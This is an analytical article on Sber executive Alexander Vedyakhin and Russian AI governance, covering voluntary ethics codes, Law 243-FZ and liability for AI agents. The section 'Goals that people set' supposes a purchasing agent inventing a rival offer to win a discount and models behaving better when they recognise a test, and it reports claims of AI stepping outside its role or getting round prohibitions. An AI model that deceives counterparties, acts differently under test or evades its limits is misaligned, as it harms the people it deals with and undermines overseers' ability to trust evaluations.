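# Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber on AI governance, ethics and regulation in Russia

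## Vedyakhin's posts at Sber, the AI Alliance and its ethics codes

Alexander Vedyakhin is a Russian banker who speaks for much of the country's artificial intelligence industry. He is first deputy chairman of the executive board of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which trades as Sber and develops the GigaChat models. He also chairs the supervisory board of the Alliance in the Field of AI (the AI Alliance), Russia's main AI industry association. It is unrelated to the international AI Alliance that IBM and Meta founded. In speeches and interviews, he defends voluntary ethics codes, light legislation, human responsibility for what AI systems do, and models that Russia builds for itself. Many of these statements were published in press releases from Sber or the AI Alliance, which have an interest in how they sound.

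Vedyakhin has spent most of his career at Sber. According to ESG Congress' undated profile, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, he worked at its Volgograd branch from 1999 to 2008, rising from senior cashier-controller to deputy manager, and then held senior posts at Sberbank in Ukraine and at DenizBank in Turkey. He became the group's chief risk officer in 2015, with the bank's AI Laboratory in his risk department, and took his present post in June 2018. He ranks below Herman Gref, who has been chief executive since 2007. The profile lists the AI Laboratory and a data science division among the areas he supervises, along with retail banking, corporate and investment banking, insurance and problem assets, so AI is only part of his job. Sber's technical AI executives, such as Andrey Belevtsev and Anton Frolov, are responsible for building the models. Vedyakhin is an economist who came to AI through credit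 risk, and his role is to explain what the bank and the industry want.

The Russian state holds 50 per cent plus one share of Sber, so a rule that costs the bank money also costs the government as its majority shareholder. The bank already depends on AI in its core business of lending. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Vedyakhin told the Chinese portal iFeng that Sber had issued more than 5 trillion roubles of corporate loans with the help of AI, and that AI helps to approve 60 per cent of its mortgage deals, according to *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), a report on the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N. Sber is also one of the most outspoken organisations on how such systems should be regulated, and its employees contribute to the scholarly literature on the subject. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), who all work for Sberbank, defend the country's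 mix of statute, ethics and technical standards in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*.

### The AI Alliance

Sber, Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), the telecoms company MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund founded the AI Alliance in November 2019. According to Vedyakhin in an AI Alliance release (2025), by March 2025 it had 17 member companies and more than 100 organisations took part in its industry clubs. The six clubs cover finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecommunications, healthcare and construction, and their members work out common standards for using AI in each industry.

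The supervisory board approves the association's director. That March, when Vedyakhin already chaired the board, it chose Valeria Vorobyova, who came straight from the Ministry of Economic Development. She had headed the department there that oversaw the drafting of the national AI strategy. Yandex also has a seat on the board. According to Skoltech, a Moscow technical university, Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, is a board member and chairs the Alliance's science council.

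The Alliance cannot make law, but it influences legislation and policy through its members' government roles and by helping to draft documents. In a July 2026 interview with Sina Finance, summarised by the AI Alliance (2026), Vedyakhin said that the Alliance had "played an important role" in drafting the bill on artificial intelligence by presenting a single business position. He added that heads of member companies sit on the presidential AI task force and lead key working groups. In the release's own wording, the "important role" becomes a "key" one. This is a trade association's account of its own influence, and it does not identify any clause of Law 243-FZ, Russia's 2026 law on supporting AI, that came from the Alliance. The claim about task force membership is more concrete, and it means that regulated companies are present where the state prepares policy. Neznamov and colleagues also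 report that when the government's framework for regulating AI and robotics expired at the end of 2024, an industry body they call the "Association for Artificial Intelligence", apparently the Alliance in a different translation, drafted the replacement and took it to the upper house of parliament and the digital ministry.

### The general code of 2021

The Alliance's best-known product is its AI ethics code, which the first companies signed in October 2021 at a forum on AI ethics. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) lists Sberbank, Yandex, VK, Rostelecom, MTS and Gazprom Neft among them, along with the Direct Investment Fund and two technical universities. The Alliance developed the text with support from the Ministry of Economic Development, the government's Analytical Center and academics. HSE University in Moscow says it also took part.

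The code covers civilian AI only, and the original text, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), confines it to matters that Russian law does not yet regulate. Its principles come under six headings:

- the interests and rights of human beings come first;
- those who create and use AI must acknowledge their responsibility;
- humans always answer for the consequences;
- AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it benefits people;
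- the development of the technology outweighs the interests of competition;
- developers should be as open as possible about capabilities and risks.

In the later, international wording, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, the verbs show how firm each commitment is more clearly than the headings do. Signatories "must" obey national law and "must" use a system for its intended purpose. They "should" ensure human supervision and check that their algorithms do not entail intentional discrimination. They "are encouraged" to assess risks, and to tell people that they are dealing with a machine when rights or critical areas of life are at stake. In the firmest passage, on responsibility, signatories should not hand moral choice over to an AI system, and a person or company must always answer for what the system causes. According to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного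 интеллекта* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko presented the same idea to a youth festival in September 2026 as an extract from the code.

The clause on discrimination does not apply where a company openly declares that it sorts users by characteristics such as age or social and economic status. This exception seems to suit a bank that grades borrowers, though insurers and mobile operators segment their customers too.

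The code sets no fine, suspension or expulsion for signatories that break it, and no procedure for hearing cases. It has ways to encourage compliance instead. Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer, preferably on joining or within two months, which *From Principles to Practice*, a conference article on the code, treats as the distinctive feature of the Russian model. A Commission considers applications to join and keeps a public register. Signatories may compile a public set of best and worst practices, which could in theory embarrass some of them. Joining and following the code also "may be taken into account" when support measures are granted.

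According to the website for the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, anyone who has encountered an unethical use of AI can write to the Commission, which will review the complaint and reply. The Commission's chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and the lead author of the article on Russia's regulatory path. A customer complaining about a Sber algorithm would therefore be writing to a body chaired by a Sber executive, and the code has no rule on recusal. The other commissioners come from universities, law, medicine and rival companies such as Yandex, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

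The number of signatories has grown quickly and in jumps. Neznamov counted more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions in July 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024). The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined in a single ceremony on 18 September, and DataGuidance, a legal information service, put the total after that event at 820. The register has since reached 1,294, so about a third of all signatories joined on that one day. The code sets no test that an applicant's systems must pass first, so the total shows how widely the code has spread but very little about how signatories behave.

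Vedyakhin tends to use the code this way. At an economic forum in 2023 he announced that more than 200 organisations had joined, and in the March 2025 release he listed "over 850" signatories among the Alliance's achievements, next to a ranking of universities.

### The codes for medicine

Medical AI in Russia has had two codes of ethics, and a draft that would merge them has existed since June 2026. The Commission set up a working group on medical AI in July 2023, according to the AI Alliance (2023). Its members have included developers of diagnostic software, medical academics and staff of Sber and its medical AI company. The Ministry of Health introduced its own code in December 2024, before the Alliance had a text ready to sign. GxP News' *The Russian Ministry of Health has created a Code of Ethics* (2024) lists the ministry code's basic principles as limited autonomy for AI systems,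 patient safety and confidentiality of data. The Alliance held the signing ceremony for its medical code on 25 April, apparently in 2025. Thirty organisations have signed it, according to the AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare*, compared with well over a thousand for the general code.

The merged draft is the work of the ministry's chief specialists, several medical universities, Moscow State University, a financial technology association and outside experts. According to the AI Alliance's *At the conference “Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations”* (2026), under the draft doctors keep the leading role in clinical decisions, patients should know when AI is used in their care, and each system's ethical impact should be assessed. The Alliance describes the draft as a step in "soft regulation", which relies on voluntary codes,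 standards and trial regimes, with few binding duties. The Alliance promised a final version for August 2026; the code's own page has the first edition and repeats that promise.

Vedyakhin has said more about the risks of AI in medicine than about the medical codes. When he listed for iFeng the fields where mistakes are most serious, he put healthcare first, because there "the price of an error is a person's health". The same month, he told another Chinese outlet, GeekPark, that the cost of error in healthcare is "too high", and gave this as a reason for "controlled autonomy", the Alliance's phrase for first letting AI act alone in routine work. The AI Alliance's release of the interview, *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), ends by citing a medical code "already adopted" with the medical community. Those words are the Alliance's, and they can only refer to the earlier code, since the merged one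 was still out for consultation.

Suppose a hospital that has signed the medical code uses software to read chest scans. The software marks a scan showing an early tumour as clear, and a radiologist accepts the result. The patient learns eight months later that the scan showed a tumour.

Under the principles of the 2026 draft, the hospital should have told the patient about the software, left the diagnosis to the radiologist in practice as well as on paper, and weighed the system's ethical impact. The general code, which sectoral codes may build on, also calls for records of how the system ran and of significant human decisions. It encourages everyone in the chain, from the data supplier to the hospital, to work out after the error who was responsible for which part, and developers to warn each other about critical vulnerabilities. A hospital that did all this would be well placed to find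 out what went wrong, and its next patients would be safer.

If the hospital does none of it, the patient can write to the Commission and will get an answer. But the general code gives the Commission no power to open the hospital's records, make the developer withdraw the software or award compensation. Only the law imposes binding requirements. Software of this kind counts as a medical device, and the Federal Health Care Supervision Service has to register it. Невинная (2026), in *ИИ в здравоохранении*, gives the number of registered AI devices as 57 and says that more than 17 million images passed through such systems in 2025. The lawyer Kristina Vysotskaya holds that AI in medicine may serve only as an auxiliary tool and that the doctor is liable for the decision, as Баталина (2026) reported in *Юрист оценила возможную ответственность за ошибки ИИ в медицине*. Health Minister Mikhail Murashko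 also said in November 2026 that the final decision is the doctor's, according to Кашеварова (2026), in *Мурашко об ИИ в медицине*. The principle of the doctor's leading role therefore secures the patient a human judgement, but it also makes the radiologist, who did not build the software, the first person to be blamed.

### Does a voluntary code do anything?

The obvious complaint is that companies that develop AI wrote the code for themselves and included no penalties, so a signatory can ignore it and stay on the register. The wording also makes even good-faith compliance hard to check. Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog made this point in August 2022 in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, noting that the code calls for human supervision where it is "reasonably applicable" but gives no criteria for what is reasonable. Bogatyreva thought general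 guidelines were useful but a sound regulatory foundation was more important.

In the code's defence, speakers at the Commission's July 2024 meeting argued that soft regulation lets the Russian industry develop fast, especially compared with countries that regulate AI strictly. A code also needs no vote in parliament, so it can be adopted and amended as the technology changes. The general code was in force among its signatories about five years before Law 243-FZ, although proposals for a Russian law on robots or AI go back to 2016. The Alliance has since reworked the text for foreign signatories, replacing references to Russian law with "national legislation", and the Commission has added recommendations on topics such as self-driving cars and the transparency of algorithms. New codes are also easy to start. In November 2026 Sber's insurance company proposed one for AI in medical insurance,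 with limits on what insurers may automate and a guarantee against unjustified refusals, according to Открытые системы's *В «Сбере» предложили ввести кодекс ИИ для медстрахования* (2026).

The argument from speed is much weaker in medicine. The government adopted binding rules for registering AI software as a medical device in November 2020, almost a year before the general code existed. The Alliance's working group on medical ethics began in 2023, and three years later its merged code was still a draft.

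## Vedyakhin's case for light regulation and the 2026 AI law

Vedyakhin made his fullest case against strict AI rules in an interview with Reuters that came out on 12 December 2024, in the week of Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference. Russia had no general AI law at the time. The interview, which Inside Telecom's *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions* reprints, contains an argument in four steps:

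1. A country can lead in AI only if its scientists and large companies are free to experiment.
2. Bans and punishment stop them from experimenting.
3. The mistakes that come out of experiments do little serious harm.
4. Russia should therefore hold back from bans for as long as it can.

Vedyakhin said that technology would come to a halt without a right to experiment, and that "as soon as bans appear, we may start losing the race". He said that in Russia "people are not punished for experimenting" and that a mistake there is "not something terrible with serious consequences".

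### Experiment, punishment and harm

Progress in AI needs hardware and skilled people as well as experiment. Vedyakhin acknowledged that Western sanctions aimed to limit Russia's computing power, and some developers had fled the mobilisation of 2022, although he said that people were coming back. He put Russia six to nine months behind the United States and China on a range of measures. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index placed it lower, at 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil. Russia had no general AI law at the time, so freedom to experiment was not enough to make it a leader. But his argument requires only that this freedom be necessary, which it could still be.

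The evidence that rules put developers off is mixed. Neznamov and colleagues, the Sberbank lawyers who wrote on Russia's regulatory path, cite surveys by a government AI centre and a state pollster. The share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2023, before Vedyakhin's interview. The low share also fits his view, since light rules would bother few people, and the surveys cannot show how developers would react to bans.

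Some experiments need a law before they can start. Since 2020 Russia has had regulatory sandboxes, special legal regimes in which the government lifts particular rules for named companies so that they can run trials ordinary law would have stopped. Neznamov and colleagues count 16 of them, most in transport and health. One allows driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg for three years, and another lets Yandex test cars with nobody inside at two technology parks.

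Vedyakhin's argument depends mostly on the claim that mistakes do little harm, which is its weakest part. If the claim is false, a country that does not punish mistakes leaves the people they hurt to bear the harm. Some mistakes are harmless, such as Vedyakhin's own example of a Western model that, asked to draw the Russian dish "herring under a fur coat", would draw a fish wearing a fur coat. But a driverless lorry can injure or kill people, and Russian lawmakers had already recognised that AI mistakes can be serious. In July 2024, five months before the interview, a new law required sandbox participants to insure themselves against harm to people's life, health and property. It also provided for a commission to establish who was responsible when harm occurs.

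The harm can also be hard to see. If a faulty model at Sber turns a family down for a mortgage, they may never find out that the model was wrong, and the same fault can affect thousands of applications before anyone at the bank notices. In the same interview Vedyakhin predicted that within three to five years Russia would widely use organisations with one human owner and AI agents doing everything else. In such a company only the owner would be there to catch an error. By July 2026 he seemed to accept exceptions to the claim, telling Chinese outlets that the consequences of error in healthcare are too serious.

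A narrower version of the argument is much easier to defend. It holds that errors inside a laboratory do little harm, so the state should leave research alone and regulate particular uses. Denis Astafyev, founder of the financial platform SharesPro, argued along these lines in Бобров's *Закон для нейросети* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He pointed out that the same model can write greetings or help a doctor to analyse medical data. In medicine he wants monitoring, records of failures and repeat checks after major changes, while the same procedures for a postcard generator would only add cost. This version counts only against bans on research, not against compulsory insurance, record-keeping or a right to have a person review a decision.

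### Europe, China and the bank's own lawyers

Vedyakhin told Reuters that China and especially Europe were losing their advantage in AI through excessive regulation. Coverage focused on Europe, as in Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says*. The EU's AI Act does not take away the right to experiment that he was defending, since it exempts AI built solely for scientific research and obliges member states to set up their own regulatory sandboxes. It does ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and it puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. Those systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a bank has good reason to dislike the duties.

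China is a more awkward case for him. On 23 December 2024, eleven days after the Reuters interview, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua released its own, *Russia's Sberbank learns from China's AI dev. experience* (2024). It paraphrased him as describing China's approach as a hybrid of strong self-regulation and precise regulatory control that allows the industry to grow fast. He may have thought that China had the right method but applied too much of it. He may also have told each agency what suited its readers, or Xinhua may have polished his words, since the passage is not a direct quotation. On any of these readings, China is a problem for his argument, because he placed it well ahead of Russia and it got there with more regulation. If a country can lead under precise control, the number of rules matters less than their content.

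Neznamov and colleagues, who are lawyers at Sberbank, do not want a universal act like the EU's. They favour flexible rules because the technology changes quickly and the risks differ by sector. But their "hybrid approach" includes a good deal of binding law. They approve of the compulsory registration of medical software, the sandbox insurance and the 2023 rules under which websites must disclose that they use recommendation algorithms. They also write that driverless vehicles cannot progress unless liability for harm is assigned. They want easier access to anonymised data, fewer administrative barriers and a clear limit on developers' responsibility, as a company that trains large models would. Their position is more careful than the one Vedyakhin gave Reuters, and more useful to a legislator.

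### How the bill shrank

The Ministry of Digital Development published its first draft of an AI law on 18 March 2026. *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm BGP Litigation, calls it "soft" regulation, but its duties are extensive. Operators of AI systems would have had to keep records of incidents and switch off a dangerous system at once. Officials could have made unscheduled inspections and issued binding orders.

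By 22 June the government had cut the draft from 21 articles to 13 and changed its title from the "foundations of state regulation" of AI to "support for the development" of AI. The table compares the March draft with the final law, based on descriptions by the law firms BGP Litigation, sl.legal and Firm.One.

| | March draft | Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI technologies in general | Large foundation models, with at least one billion parameters |
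| Who has duties | Developers, operators, service owners and users | Mainly developers of sovereign and national models, model owners and large websites |
| Citizens' rights | Notice that AI is in use, an explanation, human review, appeal, compensation | None of these; users must learn who owns the content they generate |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory for synthetic audio and video | Voluntary, but services must make labels possible |
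| Harm | Each company answers for defects it could have found with reasonable care | A general clause on liability, with no specific penalties yet |

The change affects borrowers whom a bank's software rejects without human involvement. Under the March draft, they could have demanded an explanation and a new decision involving a person. Law 243-FZ gives no such right. An older rule, Article 16 of the personal data law, still forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest on automated processing alone, unless the person has consented in writing. BGP Litigation thought the March draft was weaker on this point than the older rule, because the draft set no standard for explaining a decision.

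Companies had objected most strongly to the March draft's requirement that only Russian citizens and companies build sovereign and national models, and that they assemble the training data in Russia. According to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026), Rosneft, the grid company Rosseti, MegaFon, the merged retailer Wildberries and Russ, and several unnamed industry associations warned that such rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent and double the time needed to launch products. They said that all Russian models use foreign components and open datasets, and that there is too little public text in Russian. These estimates come from companies with a stake in the outcome, but their point about data is hard to dismiss. The government dropped the requirement, along with a ban on "cross-border" AI that had raised fears for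 access to foreign models, as ComNews reported in *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026).

The government sent the bill to the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June. Deputies passed it in first reading on 7 July and in second and third readings the next day. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The signed text appeared on the official portal on 26 July.

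The law has no bans on research, few duties and as yet no penalties, which is close to what Vedyakhin asked for in 2024. It is unclear whether he or the Alliance brought this about. Neither he, Sber nor the Alliance appears to have commented in public on the drafts while the government was rewriting them, and SecurityLab does not name any of them among the objectors. Vedyakhin later claimed an "important role" for the Alliance but did not link it to any of the cuts. Senator Artem Sheikin claimed some of the credit for an upper-house group, saying that it had worked on AI regulation for five years and that some of its proposals had gone into the law, as Кондратьева reported in *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал, какой вклад СФ внес в закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

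### What Law 243-FZ provides

The law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and, in specific tasks, achieves results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity. Deputies reworded the bill's mention of "self-learning" between readings. The final text, as reported in the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), refers to an ability to improve one's own functions and become more accurate by analysing new data. The definition is very broad, but this matters little because the law's working provisions apply to large foundation models, which must also serve as a base for other software and handle many different tasks. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), an analysis of the text the Duma passed, gives GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples.

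This leaves out a lot of the AI used to make decisions about people. Credit-scoring models and programs that analyze chest scans usually do one job, and many have far fewer than a billion parameters. Vedyakhin's claim about harmless mistakes is least convincing for these systems, and the new law changes nothing for most of them.

Two categories of large model qualify for support. A **sovereign model** is one developed by a Russian-controlled company that can reproduce the whole cycle, including training, with its own resources. A **national model** also needs a Russian-controlled developer but may contain foreign components under an open licence. Both must keep their data in Russian data centres and pass a check for conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Control means holding more than half of the votes, so the state's majority in Sber makes it Russian-controlled.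 In June, SecurityLab reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sber's model met the sovereign criteria and Yandex's the national ones.

The support is still vague. Firm.One lists the right to train models, to insure against liability, and to take part in writing ethical rules and proposals for state policy. Companies hardly need a new law to buy insurance, so a statutory role in writing ethics rules is more useful to them, especially to those that have already written a code through the Alliance. Access to data may be the most valuable support, since the government will decide how developers can train on the contents of state information systems. In return, developers must take safety measures, set rules for how their model is used and retired, and keep technical documentation.

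Developers of sovereign and national models also get an exception from copyright. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), they may train on a work without the owner's consent if they acquired their copy lawfully, or if the work is public and no technical barrier restricts access to it. The final text has this exception, although ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) reported that almost everything on copyright had been removed from the June bill. Elena Butaeva, a legal scholar at the Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University, objected to the exception in *Закон об ИИ признает, что искусственный интеллект может быть лучше человека* (2026), writing that a person who uses someone else's work must credit the author, while the law does not require this of a model.

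Model owners must make it possible to include a warning in generated audio, video and images, and websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people mark AI content when they post it. Nobody has to use these labels, so the rules help honest users but do little against someone who makes a fake video to deceive people.

The law also lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models, which works like a ban on other models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions state information systems as an example. Models already in use in such fields on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032 if their data remains in Russia. Vedyakhin warned in 2024 that bans would make Russia lose the race, but this one would shut out foreign and small domestic competitors, and Sber would probably benefit.

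The March draft would have let the Bank of Russia, which supervises Sber, set quality requirements for "trusted" models in the financial sector. The government deleted the "trusted" category in June, and the final law gives the Bank of Russia only general powers over the use of large models.

The provisions that sl.legal calls "general organisational" have been in force since 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, copyright and developers' duties start on 1 March 2027. Most of the detail will come in government decrees, which will set out how a model gets its status, who checks it and where it has a monopoly. Officials and leading technology companies discussed the decrees in August, including rules on updating models, according to Бевза's *На площадке АНО "Цифровая экономика" обсудили подзаконные акты по ИИ* (2026). In October the digital ministry said it was preparing six decrees. An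 outside group has published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI.

### The critics and the largest firms

Natalya Kasperskaya, who co-founded Kaspersky Lab and runs the security company InfoWatch, criticized the shortened bill days before the vote. BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026) summarizes the critics' case that the bill does not protect citizens' rights, leaves key terms unexplained and may entrench the largest players. A comparison with the March draft supports the critics on citizens' rights. Butaeva similarly complains that the law defines the position of developers but does not address users.

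Butaeva also thinks the deputies rushed, and believes they did so because the professional community asked them to, to avoid slowing the technology down. The Duma held its final vote thirteen days after receiving the bill. Valentin Malykh, who leads language-model development at an MTS company, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that bills took about half a year on average in the last Duma, while new frontier models now appear every week. Speed is an advantage in this field, but the deputies saved time by leaving the difficult parts of the law for later.

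Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, has defended its aims without answering these points directly. He said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color" and to encourage its use in critically important fields. Those aims explain why the state supports domestic models, but not why the bill dropped citizens' rights. BFM.ru reported that some businesses preferred the new text to the old one, though they admitted it had disputable clauses. The outlet's June article on the rewrite was headlined *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* (2026), "many of business's fears were heard".

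The charge of favouring large firms is harder to settle, because strict rules can favour them too. Bobrov notes that a big company can pay for tests, expert reviews and lawyers, while the same costs may sink a small developer. The June cuts spared small firms much of that expense. But the law's benefits go to companies that can train a model with at least a billion parameters on Russian infrastructure, and few can. Firm.One's lawyers warn that state support and reserved markets could bring such developers under the antimonopoly rules for dominant companies, which forbid them to refuse access to data without good reason or to discriminate between customers. So Kasperskaya's objection is stronger against the law's privileges than against its duties.

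Even supporters of the law consider it unfinished. On the day of the vote, Anatoly Aksakov, who heads the Duma's financial markets committee, said it needed more work, according to Vedomosti's *Аксаков предложил доработать принятый закон об ИИ* (2026). The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, as the State Duma reported in *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). Other laws may also tighten control. Firm.One points to a draft amendment that would make AI a strategic activity, so foreign investors might need state approval to buy into a company that merely uses AI components in its products.

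## Liability, risk and how far AI agents may act alone

The general liability clause in Law 243-FZ matters most for AI agents. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as comparing suppliers, negotiating a price and placing the order, while a chatbot only answers questions. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Vedyakhin talked to several outlets about how much companies should let agents do on their own.

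### Controlled autonomy

Vedyakhin favours "controlled autonomy", in which an agent gets less freedom the more harm an error could do. The AI Alliance's release of his GeekPark interview gives a rough scale. An agent that books the wrong ticket does little damage, but a mistaken loan costs many times more because the agent is committing the bank's money. The highest risks are in healthcare and in complex production chains, where an agent's decisions have to fit with the physical safety of the process. He said agents will be ready for critical infrastructure only when developers "have accumulated reliability statistics on routine tasks".

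This is sensible, and it is roughly how companies treat new employees. But Vedyakhin gave no figure for how reliable an agent must be and named nobody outside the company who would check, so for now Sber decides when its own agents are reliable enough to be given more freedom.

The statistics are also hard to collect. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of making no mistakes, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5 per cent. So 3,000 faultless ticket bookings show an error rate under one in a thousand. Showing a rate under one in a million takes three million faultless tasks, and a power grid might need an even lower rate.

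Even then, the result holds only for tasks like the ones in the sample. Three million ticket bookings are almost no help in predicting how an agent would handle a failing electrical transformer. In lending, a borrower may default two years after the decision, and when a bank refuses a sound company, nobody finds out that it would have repaid. Each new version of a model also starts with a short record. Sergei Karpovich of the IT group T1 told Bobrov that compulsory approval of every model update would take considerable resources and still not guarantee an absence of errors. That is a fair objection to a regulator checking every update, but a company that relies on last year's statistics has no such guarantee either.

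### Goals that people set

Vedyakhin's confidence also depends on a claim he made to GeekPark: "Currently, models lack the ability to set their own goals". He concluded that the task is to build "practical, hands-on" AI rather than to race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most tasks). This does not really follow, since the companies racing for AGI are trying to build abilities that models lack today. Sber is also some months behind the leaders, which gives it its own reasons to prefer a different goal.

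The premise may be true but offer little protection, because an agent that never chooses its own goal still has to choose the steps towards the goal it was given, and those steps can do damage. For example, a company's purchasing agent told to get the lowest possible price for steel could win a discount by inventing a rival offer, even though nobody had asked it to lie.

A lending agent could go wrong while pursuing a goal set by the bank. If told to reduce defaults, it could refuse every company less than three years old, and the bank would receive the complaints.

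Tests may miss such behaviour, because models can sometimes tell a test from real work. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate its safety. Statistics from real routine work are harder to distort in this way, which is a point in favour of Vedyakhin's approach.

Some Russian politicians have raised the risk that AI will overstep its instructions. Senator Artem Sheikin said the world saw the need for clear limits in July 2026, when an AI system at OpenAI stepped outside its assigned role, according to Литвинов's *Сенатор Шейкин* (2026). Vladimir Putin said at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November that neural networks were becoming cleverer and more cunning and were even trying to get round some prohibitions, as Балакирев (2026) reported in *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека*. In the published accounts of the Shanghai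 interviews, Vedyakhin discusses harm to patients and unsafe production, but not AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

### Fear of liability

Vedyakhin also told the conference that almost anyone can now create an agent in ordinary language, without programming. He explained why companies do not use agents more: "Technology is no longer a barrier. The barrier is fear of responsibility." According to В городе N, he also blamed the lack of adequate regulation and said that risk management and legislation were falling behind the technology.

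Vedyakhin's complaint in Shanghai about too few rules is compatible with his warning to Reuters nineteen months earlier that bans could make Russia lose the AI race. A ban stops a company from doing something, while a rule on who pays for a mistaken order lets the company work out its risk and then insure against it, charge for it or stay away. He wanted control systems, explainable decisions and legal rules to develop alongside the technology, and did not ask for slower development.

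In 2024 Vedyakhin played down the consequences of mistakes. If he had been right, companies would have little liability to fear. By 2026 he had changed his mind and put the consequences of an error at the centre of his scheme, which is the better view.

Vedyakhin's claim that technology is no longer a barrier fits badly with his view that agents should be kept out of critical infrastructure until they have a record of reliability, because reliability is a property of the technology. Building an agent has become easy, but the technology still limits how far one can be trusted.

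Sber has a commercial interest in reducing the fear. The Russian stand in Shanghai showed GigaNetwork, a platform where agents from different companies negotiate, and GigaAgent, which the Alliance describes as "self-developing". In Kommersant's *«Россия по причине ограничений научилась делать суверенный ИИ»* (2026), an interview from 1 December, Vedyakhin said Sber's analysts estimate that agents could save between 12 trillion and just over 40 trillion roubles in wages. He also cited the national strategy's target of 11.2 trillion roubles for the economic effect of all AI. Even the low estimate for agents exceeds that target, so the two figures must measure different things.

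### How much Sber has automated

Sber gives AI the most autonomy in lending. Vedyakhin said in July that all the bank's loans to individuals are issued automatically, but he told iFeng the same week that AI helps to approve 60 per cent of mortgage deals. Mortgages are loans to individuals, so either he left them out of the first claim or the process he called automatic still involves a good deal of human work.

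The corporate figures have a similar problem. One account from Shanghai gives 5 trillion roubles as the combined loan portfolio of borrowers whom AI helped to assess, while the other gives it as the amount Sber had lent with AI's help. By 12 November Vedyakhin was telling investors that such lending to large and very large businesses had reached about 8 trillion roubles, according to PrimaMedia's *Ведяхин сообщил о развитии кредитования бизнеса с помощью ИИ* (2026). The increase of 3 trillion in four months may partly reflect a change in what Sber counts. None of these sums measures how far AI acts alone, because lending "with AI" also covers loans that an officer decides on after reading an AI risk score.

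The clearest case of an agent acting alone comes from the Alliance, which reports that in late 2025 Sber lent to a company for the first time with no bank employee involved from application to decision. The Alliance does not name the borrower, give the amount or say whether the loan has been repaid.

Vedyakhin put truly autonomous activity at "a few per cent", but two accounts differ on what the figure covers. One applies it to processes in which an agent works without human control, and the other to companies that use autonomous agents with a real economic effect. On either reading, most of Sber's automation is not what he means by an autonomous agent. For example, a program that applies a fixed scoring formula to a mortgage application is automatic, but it does not plan or negotiate.

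### Who answers for a bad loan

Suppose the corporate borrower is a furniture maker that asks for 50 million roubles. The agent approves the loan, missing that the company's main customer is close to bankruptcy. A year later the furniture maker stops paying.

Under Russian law the agent is not a party to the contract. A program can already take part in a deal within the authority a person has given it, as Компьютерра's *В России хотят определить, кто отвечает за покупки, совершенные ИИ-агентами* (2026) explains, but the contract is between the bank and the client. The results for each side are fairly ordinary:

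- **The bank** loses whatever it cannot recover. It chose the system and gave it authority, so it cannot disown the contract because the software judged badly. Executives who acted unreasonably or in bad faith in approving the system could owe the bank damages under Article 53.1 of the Civil Code.
- **The client** still has to repay, since a bank's poor judgement does not cancel a debt. If the company lied in its application, it could face damages and its managers criminal charges.
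- **The developer**, if it is an outside company, answers to the bank under their contract, which may limit what it pays unless it broke the contract deliberately. If Sber built the system itself, there is no separate developer to sue.

Replacing the loan officer with an AI model changes who is blamed inside the bank for a bad loan, but the bank still bears the loss. Financial regulation is unlikely to change this soon. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) favours soft regulation and a technology-neutral approach, which suggests that the regulator will judge a loan by much the same standards whether a person or a model approved it.

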